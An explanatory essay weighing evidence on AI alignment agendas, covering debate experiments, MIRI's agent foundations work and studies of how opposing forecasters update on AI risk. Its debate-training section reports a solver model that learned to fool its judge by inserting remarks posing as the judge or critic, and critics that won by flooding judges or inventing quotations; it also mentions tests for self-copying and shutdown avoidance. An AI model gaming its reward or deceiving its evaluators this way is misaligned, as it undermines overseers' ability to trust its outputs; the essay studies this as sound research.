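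Guan and Hou argue that the failure reflects a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way language models learn, not just a lack of scale. Their experiment cannot establish this because it used small models and shallow debates, which they list as limitations. They also did not test obfuscation, because the systems failed to learn even without hidden flaws. They say the results do not refute the method. A model that cannot write a relevant subclaim would fail whether or not the theory is right, so the result should hardly change anyone's confidence in the theory.

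The second repair is therefore more than an excuse, but none of its new predictions has come true yet. Most experiments on debate have instead tested whether it helps a judge at all.

### Does debate help a judge?

Early experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues had people argue for opposing answers in one or two turns, which did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues used longer debates in which skilled human debaters could quote from a passage hidden from the judge, and the judge could take part. Debate helped in that setting, but not when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that AI debaters could also help judges who could not see the passage.

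Later in 2024, a team led by Zachary Kenton at Google DeepMind extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and images. When the debaters had no information hidden from the judge, the results were mixed and the gains smaller. This suggests that some of the earlier benefit came from debaters finding relevant passages for the judge, as debaters had found pixels in 2018.

The choice of comparison also favoured debate. These studies measured it against consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an answer and the judge asks questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that debate won when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. A judge whose only adviser is often forced to mislead will do badly, so part of debate's advantage may come from the weakness of consultancy.

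Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed both advantages. Their judges saw the whole problem, and their advisers argued only for answers they had produced themselves. A second AI system then agreed or disagreed with each answer. The researchers tested five pairs of stronger debaters and weaker judges on programming and logic puzzles. In three pairs, debate raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 percentage points under the main prompts, mostly because judges stopped accepting wrong answers. In the other two, debate made no measurable difference.

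Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal explain the split by saying that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checks what the critic says. This is plausible, but they derived it from the same five pairs it is meant to explain. Their description of the condition has also changed. In May they wrote that the judge's raw ability did not predict where debate would help, but by June, after adding mathematics problems, they described the condition in *When does debate help a weak judge?* as a capability threshold for the judge. The condition needs to stay fixed while someone tests it on new pairs.

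They also found that removing the rebuttals changed nothing and that one independent critique gave nearly all the benefit. This matters more for the core claim, because someone who thought that second opinions are useful but that the contest adds nothing would have predicted the same result. So the gains support critique in general more than they support the idea that debaters can lead a judge through a long argument to its weak point.

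The kind of judge also seems to matter. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded judges' beliefs before each debate, so that answers they already knew would not count as successes. Only the human judges corrected themselves. This result is encouraging for the original proposal but a problem for developers who want AI judges because people are too slow.

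### Training systems to debate

The 2018 proposal was to train systems through debate, but most of these experiments only had existing systems argue. A 2023 attempt to train debaters did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first gain from such training.

A larger test came from Google DeepMind in August 2026. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve competition mathematics problems. A weaker model judged each solution, and its verdict was the reward. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic, whose reward rose as the judge's confidence in the solution fell. The team knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

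Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. About a third of the way through training, roughly 90 percent of its solutions contained remarks written as if by the judge or the critic. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy rose and stayed up.

| Source of the training reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
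| The correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between the first and last rows. The difference is only two percentage points, but Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy did not collapse later in training. Outside mathematics, developers often lack correct answers to check against, so they would not know when to stop training.

When they deliberately weakened the judge, a rebuttal from the solver did help. This is some evidence that the contest itself helps, and it limits the finding by Elasky and colleagues to debates without training. The evidence on whether training the critic helps also conflicts. Gould and colleagues, who approximated training by selecting the best of many attempts, found that improving the critic as well as the solver added little. Kenton and colleagues found that a critic that did not learn alongside the solver brought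 no benefit.

The way the critic won was less welcome. In early runs with no length limit, it overwhelmed the judge with long criticisms and won almost every time. The team had to limit it to 150 words, and thinks critics will learn to fool the judge unless something restrains them. Against the weakened judge, the critic routinely invented quotations. Wells and colleagues, who trained debaters on easier problems at about the same time, also saw critics win with spurious objections while the solver improved. When Kenton and colleagues instead rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, it learned only slowly.

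These results count against the claim as stated in 2018, when its proponents hoped that both systems would try to tell the truth and saw it as an advantage that neither had to take a particular side. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, now compare the critic to a defence lawyer who may argue a bad case. They accept that the critic may lie as long as the solver's first answer is correct, because developers will use only that answer. They admit that the critic's tricks do not inspire confidence.

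The narrower claim is still testable, and it did fairly well in this experiment. But "debate" referred to a broader claim in 2018, so someone who remained equally confident in "debate" through 2026 would have been confident in two different claims.

The change matters for the argument a developer would eventually have to make. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI set out what would have to be true for debate training to make a system safe:

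- The system has become good at the debate game.
- Being good at the game means that it is mostly honest.
- It will not become much less honest while in use.
- The setting in which people use it can tolerate some errors.

The researchers present this as a sketch that depends on open problems. The DeepMind experiment provides mixed evidence, mainly about the second claim. Debate made the solver more reliable, but the same model played both roles and learned to bluff in one of them. Nobody has yet shown whether the bluffing carries over to other situations.

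### What each side should have expected

Suppose a proponent initially gives a probability of 0.7, and a sceptic 0.2, to the claim that people can make debate training work well enough to supervise advanced systems. Suppose also that they agree on invented figures for how likely each main result was. The proponent should not have found the first two results very surprising, because Irving and colleagues had listed reasons why debate might fail. The sceptic thinks debate rewards persuasion, which made both results more likely.

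| Result | Chance if debate can work | Chance if it cannot | Proponent afterwards | Sceptic afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debaters can hide flaws in long arguments | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Trained critics fool the judge unless restricted | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| With restrictions, debate training improves answers | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.17 |

After all three results, both people are close to where they began, because on these figures the successes and failures nearly cancel. The two people could therefore stay half the scale apart without either reasoning badly.

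The proponent and the sceptic might disagree about the last row. The DeepMind team adjusted the game until it stopped failing, and the sceptic could say that a capable team had a 0.6 chance of finding some version that beat the baseline even if debate will not work in the end. She could base that estimate on the failed early runs the team reported. She would then finish at 0.11, slightly further from the proponent than when they started.

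None of the training results settles the problem from 2020. Competition mathematics problems have fairly short solutions, which leave little room to hide one false step among a thousand. A better test would plant flaws in long arguments without telling either debater where they are, then compare the original rules with prover-estimator debate. If prover-estimator debate fixes the problem, it should reject the false arguments and still accept stable true ones. Guan and Hou plan a test of this kind as the last step of their research, after the systems have learned to play the debate game.

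If both people gave the repair a 0.8 chance of passing when debate can work and a 0.2 chance when it cannot, a pass would raise the proponent's probability that debate can work from 0.66 to 0.89 and the sceptic's from 0.17 to 0.45. A failure would lower them to 0.33 and 0.05.

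## Agent foundations: judging an agenda with few decisive tests

Agent foundations is harder to test than debate, where a proponent and a sceptic can at least name an experiment that would shift both their views. Agent foundations researchers mostly propose definitions and prove theorems, and a theorem about an idealised agent cannot fail an experiment the way a lie detector can. Outsiders therefore have to judge the agenda by how much its researchers have produced, what other experts think of the work, and what the researchers say about their own progress. Most of this evidence concerns the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that took up the agenda in 2013.

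### A claim about the problem and a claim about the solution

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out MIRI's research plan in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They argued that testing alone cannot justify trust in a system smarter than its designers, because such a system may find strategies that nobody imagined. They cited an experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm that had to build an oscillator turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. They thought people should understand precisely what problem a very capable system is meant to solve, and why to expect it to succeed, before relying on it.

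Soares and Fallenstein took computer chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of possible moves and works backwards from the end. Nobody could run the full search, but programmers could now see what their practical shortcuts had to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description of general intelligence. One gap in the existing mathematical ideal of learning is that it treats the learner as separate from the world it observes, whereas a real AI system is part of that world.

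The agenda combines two claims:

- **The problem claim:** people cannot reliably align very capable systems without a mathematical understanding of agency that does not yet exist.
- **The solution claim:** this research can supply that understanding in time for developers to use it.

Someone can accept the first claim and reject the second. Soares and Fallenstein asserted something close to both. They called it crucial that certain theoretical insights come first, while admitting that in many fields the applications came before the theory. They also chose problems they considered concrete enough for immediate progress, and an outsider can check whether that progress followed.

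It is harder to say what the finished theory would have to do. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, Rice and Manheim (2022) identified four arguments for the research and found that proponents had sometimes used several of them or left it unclear which one they meant. The most modest is that the work clarifies some safety problems. Another, which MIRI calls deconfusion, is that people have no hope of aligning advanced AI while they remain so confused about agency, so the research is worth doing even if it never produces an exact theory. A stronger argument requires a theory precise enough to build at least one safe system from scratch, and the strongest requires one that predicts how any AI system will behave. Nobody can measure this confusion, so an outsider could recognise success or failure much more easily under the last two arguments.

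Rice and Manheim also point out that every argument except the modest one assumes that safety research based on machine learning is unlikely to succeed. The case for agent foundations therefore depends partly on how well other agendas do.

### Logical induction and its reviewers

MIRI's best-known result concerns mathematical statements that would take too long to check. Ordinary probability theory requires a reasoner to be certain of everything that follows from her beliefs, so it gives no guidance about a distant digit of pi that she has not calculated. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI described a procedure called logical induction, which treats probabilities as prices in a market. The prices must be set so that no trader whose strategy can be computed reasonably quickly can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. They proved that under this condition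 the probabilities become consistent in the long run and come to reflect patterns before anyone proves them. The procedure is far too slow to use, and its guarantees, like the theorems on merging opinions, put no limit on how long this takes.

How much this supports the solution claim depends on why someone doubted it. Rice and Manheim describe two kinds of doubt. The AI safety researchers Rohin Shah and Paul Christiano suspected that good reasoning is too messy for a precise theory. Daniel Dewey, a program officer at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, doubted that even a precise theory would help, since earlier mathematical ideals of a rational agent had not seemed applicable to real AI systems. Logical induction gave an exact answer to a question that had looked hopelessly vague, which is some evidence against the first doubt but does little to answer the second.

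Open Philanthropy had reviewed the agenda in 2016, when it was deciding whether to give MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years. MIRI chose five recent results for the review. Four technical advisors, seven computer science professors and a graduate student took part, and Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. The reviewers found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output with what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and it gave MIRI $500,000.

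One paper impressed its reviewer, while reviewers disagreed about another. The advisors generally did not think solving MIRI's problems would be crucial, though some thought it could be valuable. Christiano, who had thought about these topics the longest, tended to be the most optimistic. The advisors agreed most strongly that the work was unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within twenty years.

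MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had time for much more discussion, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that is right, a favourable review is strong evidence of progress, and an unfavourable one is only weak evidence against it. Suppose the chance of a favourable review is 20 percent if MIRI has made substantial progress and 5 percent if it has not. A favourable review then multiplies the odds of progress by 4, and an unfavourable one multiplies them by 0.84.

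In 2017, Open Philanthropy received a very favourable review of MIRI's work on logical induction, which only Dewey and Christiano had assessed in 2016 because MIRI had asked to keep it confidential. The new reviewer was an outstanding machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety, and Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody comparable who was so excited about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) gives this review as the main reason for a new grant of $3.75 million over three years. The other reason was that Open Philanthropy had by then made more grants in the field, so a large one would look less like a special endorsement of MIRI.

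One enthusiast among many doubters should not change an outsider's mind very much. With the invented figures above, the opinions of nine unimpressed reviewers and one impressed reviewer together multiply the odds of progress by 0.85. If the nine were unimpressed for a shared reason, such as too little time with the work, their opinions count for less and the ten together raise the odds. Open Philanthropy reached a suitably limited conclusion after considering its advisors' opinions and arguments. It remained sceptical on balance, but had become much more confident that the research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable.

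Admiration for logical induction is also mainly evidence about technical quality, while much of the doubt in 2016 was about relevance. Open Philanthropy wrote that year that a renewal after two years would probably require a stronger case for relevance, impressive results from MIRI's newer machine learning agenda, or some other new benefit. When it added about $2.65 million in 2019, it saw the basic pros and cons much as before. Its grants had never depended on believing the agenda's core claims. It also valued MIRI's early work describing the alignment problem and thought the field needed people who were pessimistic about standard approaches.

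### What MIRI gave up, and what it kept

By then MIRI had moved most of its effort elsewhere. In *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), MIRI's senior staff reported that human-level AI now seemed likely to arrive sooner than they had believed. The same year MIRI started new, more engineering-heavy projects, most of them unpublished. The aim was to find a practical basis for building alignable AI without the training methods behind today's neural networks.

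At the end of 2019 MIRI described its progress as steady, though it was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), its executive director Nate Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". He could not tell whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Even the people doing the work therefore faced Duhem's problem, and outsiders are in a worse position to solve it because they cannot read most of the research.

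The failure of the 2017 projects bears only indirectly on agent foundations, which MIRI had continued to fund alongside them. In 2020 MIRI highlighted two new mathematical frameworks. Cartesian frames drops the assumption of a fixed boundary between an agent and its environment, and infra-Bayesianism deals with reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the truth. Still, the failure should lower an outsider's confidence in the solution claim a little, because the projects grew out of a similar conviction that AI needs new foundations and some of the same people led them.

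MIRI's leaders said their disappointment had not made them any less pessimistic about other groups' proposals. In January 2024 MIRI (2024) announced that it would probably prioritize policy and communications over research. It had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public and policymakers had taken the risk more seriously than it expected. By December MIRI (2024) was calling an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments suspended frontier AI research. Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky thought humanity should not attempt technical alignment until it had found a way to make people more intelligent. The January announcement included a dissenting note arguing that research remained MIRI's greater strength in the longer term and that MIRI should hire more staff for empirical work.

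MIRI's leaders lost confidence in the solution claim but kept the problem claim. Whether that is reasonable depends on what they should have expected if the problem claim were false. Suppose someone assigns a probability of 0.6 to the problem claim and 0.3 to the solution claim, and treats them as independent. Ten years then pass without a theory that developers can use. She thinks the chance of this was 0.4 if the solution claim is true. The table shows three views of how likely it was if the solution claim is false.

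| Chance of ten fruitless years if this research cannot supply the theory | Problem claim | Solution claim | Theory needed but not supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ten years | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 0.9, whether or not the theory is needed | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 if it is needed, 0.6 if it is not | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| 0.6 if it is needed, 0.9 if it is not | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.40 |

The probability of the solution claim falls a lot on every view, while that of the problem claim can stay the same, rise or fall. Someone who thinks alignment is deep and difficult if it needs a theory of agency might hold the view in the third row. Someone who thinks reasoning is messy, which makes a theory both unnecessary and hard to find, might hold the view in the last row. The fruitless years do not settle which of them is right.

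In the second row, the person becomes more pessimistic about the future without becoming any surer that the theory is needed. MIRI could defend its growing alarm in this way. In the third row, if ten fruitless years raise confidence in the problem claim from 0.60 to 0.68, then a usable theory within ten years would have had to lower it to 0.45. A proponent who takes slow progress as a sign that the theory is essential should therefore accept that quick success would have made it look less essential. If she would not have accepted this, slow progress should not change her confidence in the problem claim.

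### Late results and a moving deadline

Proponents can reply that ten years is too short a trial, because conceptual work may produce little until someone finds the right definition, and then produce a lot at once. They also think other agendas look more productive because they avoid the hard part. MIRI's 2024 announcement describes most work in the field as either unrelated to the core difficulties or assuming them away.

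The possibility of a late breakthrough is a fair reason to expect few early results, but their absence still matters. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that agent foundations will yield a usable theory within twenty years and, if it does, that the breakthrough is equally likely in any of those years. After five years without one, the chance of a breakthrough by year twenty falls to 43 percent. It falls to 33 percent after ten years and 20 percent after fifteen. Someone who expected the breakthrough near the end could keep their confidence at 50 percent for longer, but would have to lose it faster if the last few years also passed without one.

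A shorter deadline can lower the agenda's chance of success more than any research result can. If, after ten years, she learns that dangerous systems will arrive in year twelve instead of year twenty, the chance of having a theory in time drops from 33 to 7 percent. Soares and Fallenstein expected their work to help whether smarter-than-human systems came in ten years or a hundred. In a late 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median forecast put human-level AI nine years away. The leading systems have continued to come from deep learning, the case in which Open Philanthropy's advisors had expected the agenda to be least useful.

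Critics object that outsiders have no reason to believe in a programme if no result can count against it. MIRI's history is a partial answer, because its leaders abandoned their main project and said so publicly. The objection is stronger against the problem claim, because a proponent can explain away both the successes and the failures of safety methods on present models, so an outsider can't use either to judge whether the theory is necessary. When MIRI (2025) appealed for donations, one commenter asked for concrete reasons a rational funder should choose it over other organisations.

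The theoretical approach still has supporters elsewhere. In *Sequent*, Irving (who co-wrote the original debate proposal), Alex HT and colleagues describe a new nonprofit that will pursue theoretical and empirical projects. They think the AI companies' experimental programmes are unlikely to provide confidence before anyone trains a superintelligent system. This view is close to the problem claim. They also say that all their own projects could fail.

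### One researcher's yearly reports

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of abstraction with David Lorell, publishes regular reports on his plan for alignment. In *The Plan* (2023), he hoped that researchers would first resolve basic confusions about agency and abstraction, so that interpretability would work reliably. They would then look for a concept inside an AI system that describes a good goal, and redirect the system's search towards it. He treats this as one of several possible routes and tries to work on obstacles that many of them share.

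The 2023 version of the plan leaves its goal open. According to a commenter on *The Plan* (2022), Wentworth had earlier aimed at human values because he considered them harder than making a system accept correction, so solving the harder problem would solve both. The plan keeps its assumption about abstraction, which is that different minds learning about the same world tend to arrive at much the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell spent most of 2023 and 2024 on what they call natural latents. A natural latent is roughly a summary that explains why the parts of a system vary together and that an observer can work out from only some of the parts, as one can estimate a gas's temperature from a small sample.

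Unlike much of the agenda, this work can be tested now. *The Plan* (2025) proposes that researchers get feedback by applying the mathematics to ordinary physical systems and seeing whether it fits. The choice of systems matters a great deal, because if researchers test the theory only on systems that people already understand, it may pass even if most of the world is messier. For example, the update notes that almost all technical diagrams share one format, and raises the question of whether that format is a general feature of high-level descriptions. A commenter suggested instead that people draw diagrams only of things simple enough to follow. Nobody draws one to explain why methanol freezes at −98°C and not −96°C, because it would need far too many arrows.

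A commenter on *The Plan* (2025) recalled that Wentworth and Lorell had estimated a year earlier that they would need to be three to four times as productive to be basically on track. The commenter thought even this was optimistic, and accused them of jumping from a few examples to a general theory. Another commenter compared the search for a formula for good concepts to a search for the formula for a strong economy. Outsiders rarely get a numerical estimate like Wentworth's from a theoretical agenda, and he can revise it publicly in later updates.

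Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that only one to ten full-time staff work on the agenda, which partly explains its slow progress. Reviews of the field may also undercount such work. Arb Research admits that its survey mostly captures research on problems that people already know how to write papers about.

### Results that would tell the two sides apart

Some apparent successes would not settle whether agent foundations is a good agenda. Soares and Fallenstein expected that smarter-than-human systems would by default have incentives to deceive their operators. Evidence of deception in AI systems supports that expectation, but it does not favour agent foundations over interpretability or debate, whose proponents also worry about deception. Another elegant theorem would reassure people who doubt that precise theories of reasoning exist, but it would not address Dewey's doubt.

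To answer Dewey, the theory would have to prove useful on a real system. For example, researchers could use natural latents to predict which internal concepts two separately trained neural networks will share. Someone outside the agenda should choose the networks, and the prediction should beat a simple similarity measure that uses no theory. The Shallow Review entry also includes a second theory of concepts, called condensation. If it picked out the same concepts by a different route, the agreement would be hard to explain if concepts were just messy.

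The problem claim needs a different kind of test, because a successful theory might be useful without being necessary. Proponents could predict how a particular safety method will fail as models become more capable, and explain why only a better understanding of agency would prevent the failure. If the method kept working well past the predicted point of failure, or if engineers fixed it without the theory, that should lower confidence in the problem claim.

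Suppose a theory-based prediction about neural networks has a 30 percent chance of succeeding if the solution claim is true and a 3 percent chance if it is false. The first figure is low because the theory is immature. A success would raise a sceptic's credence in the claim from 10 to 53 percent and a proponent's from 40 to 87 percent. A single failure would lower the proponent's credence only to 32 percent, so she could reasonably carry on. Five independent failures would lower it to 12 percent, close to where the sceptic began.

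## What happened when people who disagreed examined the evidence together

Proponents and critics of an agenda can often work out in theory which results would bring their views closer. Psychologists and forecasting researchers have measured what people actually do when they share evidence. Their studies cover public policy, other sciences and forecasts of AI risk, so they are relevant to how alignment researchers are likely to treat evidence, but not to which agenda is right.

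### Mixed evidence on the death penalty

In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published an experiment on whether mixed evidence makes opponents disagree more. They surveyed 151 Stanford students about capital punishment and chose 48 with firm and consistent views, half in favour and half against. Each student read two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it does not. They saw each study's result first, then its method, criticisms of it and the researchers' replies.

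Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, give the students' average ratings, on scales from −8 to 8.

| | Supporters of the death penalty | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the study that found deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| Quality of the study that found none | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| Reported change in support after both studies | 1.5 | −1.7 |

After seeing only the results, both sides reported moving in the direction of the evidence. Their views moved apart once they had read the details and criticisms. Each side thought the study it agreed with was better, and each reported ending up more convinced of its original view. This fits Kelly's account of people who search harder for faults in studies whose findings they dislike.

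The last row of the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because the students estimated their own change of mind. Someone asked how much two studies changed her view may just report which side she is on. Later researchers measured people's views before and after the reading, and according to Guess and Coppock, none of them found polarization. The 1979 experiment also had no comparison group, since every student read the same mixed evidence.

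Guess and Coppock repeated the experiment in 2014 with 118 people online and got the same pattern, including the self-reported polarization. They also randomly assigned several hundred others to read different numbers of favourable and unfavourable studies. Comparing these groups showed that people's beliefs moved in the direction of the evidence, whichever side they started on. Each unfavourable study lowered conservatives' belief in deterrence by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and each favourable one raised liberals' belief by about 0.3 points. Support for the death penalty itself moved less, which is reasonable because people have other grounds for supporting or opposing it.

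In another of their experiments, people watched videos about the minimum wage. Even those with extreme starting positions responded to both sides. Favourable videos raised their preferred minimum wage by about 71 cents an hour, and unfavourable ones lowered it by about $1.54.

### Scientists who preferred agreeable studies

People trained in science still rate studies more highly when the results agree with what they already believe. Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, found this in both advanced graduate students and practising scientists. To test the practising scientists, he wrote to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics of the paranormal and asked each to judge a hypothetical telepathy experiment. He varied the quality of the method and whether the experiment found telepathy.

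According to *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), 38 percent of the parapsychologists and 30 percent of the sceptics replied. Both groups gave better ratings to experiments that matched their views. This tendency was somewhat stronger among the sceptics, but the difference was only marginally significant. In their written comments, the scientists did not criticise the well-designed experiment significantly less often than the poor one.

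Bayes' rule requires some of this. Suppose a scientist is 80 percent sure of a claim and thinks a new study has a 60 percent chance of being sound. A sound study gives the right answer 90 percent of the time, and an unsound one is no better than a coin toss. If the study supports the claim, she should raise her estimate that it is sound to 69 percent. If it opposes the claim, she should lower that estimate to 44 percent, but she should also lower her confidence in the claim from 80 to 58 percent. A second study that supports the claim would then bring her back to 80. So people can rate unwelcome evidence harshly and still learn from it, as Guess and Coppock's participants did, but it is a mistake to lower the rating without also becoming less confident in the claim.

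Koehler found that whether a study's results agreed with readers' beliefs affected their general verdicts on its quality more than their specific, analytical judgements. He also sent some of the parapsychologists a version with no results, which they could judge only on its method. These are reasons to have reviewers judge the lie detector's test cases without seeing the results, and to ask them about each case rather than whether the test was fair overall.

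### A tournament that rewarded persuasion

People might change their views more if they had months to argue and a reason to listen, rather than an hour or so to read two summaries. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict, ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 forecasters took part. Eighty were superforecasters, who had a record of accurate short-term predictions, and 89 were experts, some on AI and others on subjects such as biological or nuclear risks. The organisers rewarded accurate predictions and written arguments that made other people's predictions more accurate.

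Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that AI experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views in four months of discussion. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that the two groups gave similar forecasts where there were clear past data, as with global warming, but disagreed about things that had never happened, such as a global nuclear war or an AI catastrophe. We would expect this from the merging theorems. Climate forecasters share a long run of observations and largely agree on how to interpret them, but there are no past AI catastrophes to learn from.

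The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)'s *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on the 38 short-term questions that had been resolved by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress, but superforecasters underestimated it more. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities they gave to the scores that language models later achieved.

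| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions on long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

Together, the three results favour the experts as judges of AI progress, but by much less than the ratio of about 17 to 1 obtained by multiplying the three ratios. Multiplying them would require the results to be independent, and the same general improvement in language models raised all three scores. A better forecast of exam scores also does not show that the experts were right about extinction. The groups often agreed about near-term AI developments while disagreeing about where those developments would lead.

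### Eight weeks on AI risk

Some readers of the tournament's results thought the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the case for worrying about AI. So in April and May 2023, FRI tried a smaller, more intensive format called an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what would settle their dispute. It published the results in 2024.

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, of whom nine were superforecasters. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the worried group spent a median of 31. The sceptics read a set of arguments for taking the risk seriously and questioned AI risk experts in three sessions. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and had to summarise that person's view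 before looking for questions that might change either of their minds.

| Median chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The organisers defined "existential catastrophe" as extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. Six of the eleven worried participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but the discussions seem to explain little of this change. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six said they lowered theirs because the public and policymakers were taking the risk more seriously. Only one cited something closer to an argument, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error.

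Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the result either. Both groups also expected AI to become powerful, giving about a 90 percent chance that it would outperform people at more than 95 percent of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. They differed more on when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median expected year was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics. The worried group gave a 40 percent chance of a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30 percent.

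Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining gap to different starting assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others. These assumptions are not specific to AI, so a new result about AI would not directly test them.

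The organisers chose the study's 22 participants because they disagreed strongly, so the results provide little evidence about how people with moderate views would have behaved. The worried group came largely through recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and from the effective altruism community. They may therefore have shared more assumptions than eleven people from different backgrounds would have.

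### Why the best shared question closed so little of the gap

The participants and organisers proposed about 250 questions that might explain the disagreement, most of which would have an answer by 2030. The best question for bringing the groups together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5 percent.

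An invented example helps to explain why the figure is so small.

| | Chance that testers find these abilities | Chance of catastrophe if they do | If they do not | Chance of catastrophe now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried forecaster | 60% | 35% | 10% | 25% |
| Sceptic | 10% | 5.5% | 0.5% | 1% |

The two forecasters are 24 points apart. If the testers find the abilities, the gap widens to 29.5 points, because the worried forecaster gains more points than the sceptic. If they find nothing, it shrinks to 9.5. Each forecaster can work out the gap she should expect:

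expected gap = P(found) × gap if found + P(not found) × gap if not found

The worried forecaster gets 21.5 points and the sceptic gets 11.5. Each expects the gap between their views to narrow, mainly because each expects the answer to prove the other wrong.

If they gave the finding the same probability, neither would expect the gap between them to narrow. A person's forecast today has to equal the average of her forecasts after each possible answer, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is. If both use the same weights, the average gap stays at 24 points, provided the worried forecaster remains the more worried one either way. So even a question that is important to both of them can't be expected to bring them closer unless they predict its answer differently.

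Such questions about AI risk were hard to find. Questions about alignment research mattered most to the worried group, while questions about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways mattered most to the sceptics. Near-term economic effects, which people often argue about, did not matter much to either group.

Both groups also thought it would be very informative to learn whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people trust their peers to have noticed something new. This can be sensible for each person, but it can also keep a group's views from changing if everyone waits for someone else to change their mind first.

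### Rival theories of consciousness

Scientists have used adversarial collaboration to test theories as well as to compare forecasts. The closest parallel to a contest between agendas is an experiment comparing two theories of consciousness, which the Cogitate Consortium published in *Nature* in 2025. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the front of the brain playing a central part. Integrated information theory places the basis of consciousness mainly towards the back of the brain. Proponents of both theories helped to set the predictions in advance, and the consortium then recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at images.

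Some of each theory's predictions were correct, but each theory also had a serious failure. The recordings did not show the lasting synchronisation between areas at the back of the brain that integrated information theory predicted. They also mostly lacked the burst of activity that workspace theory predicted would occur when an image disappeared.

Registering predictions does not remove Duhem's problem, and designing one experiment for several theories can make it worse. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, from a different collaboration called INTREPID, explains that an experiment may suit one theory well, while the others yield a prediction only with extra auxiliary hypotheses. Proponents of those other theories then have little confidence in the prediction, which may also concern a peripheral part of their theory.

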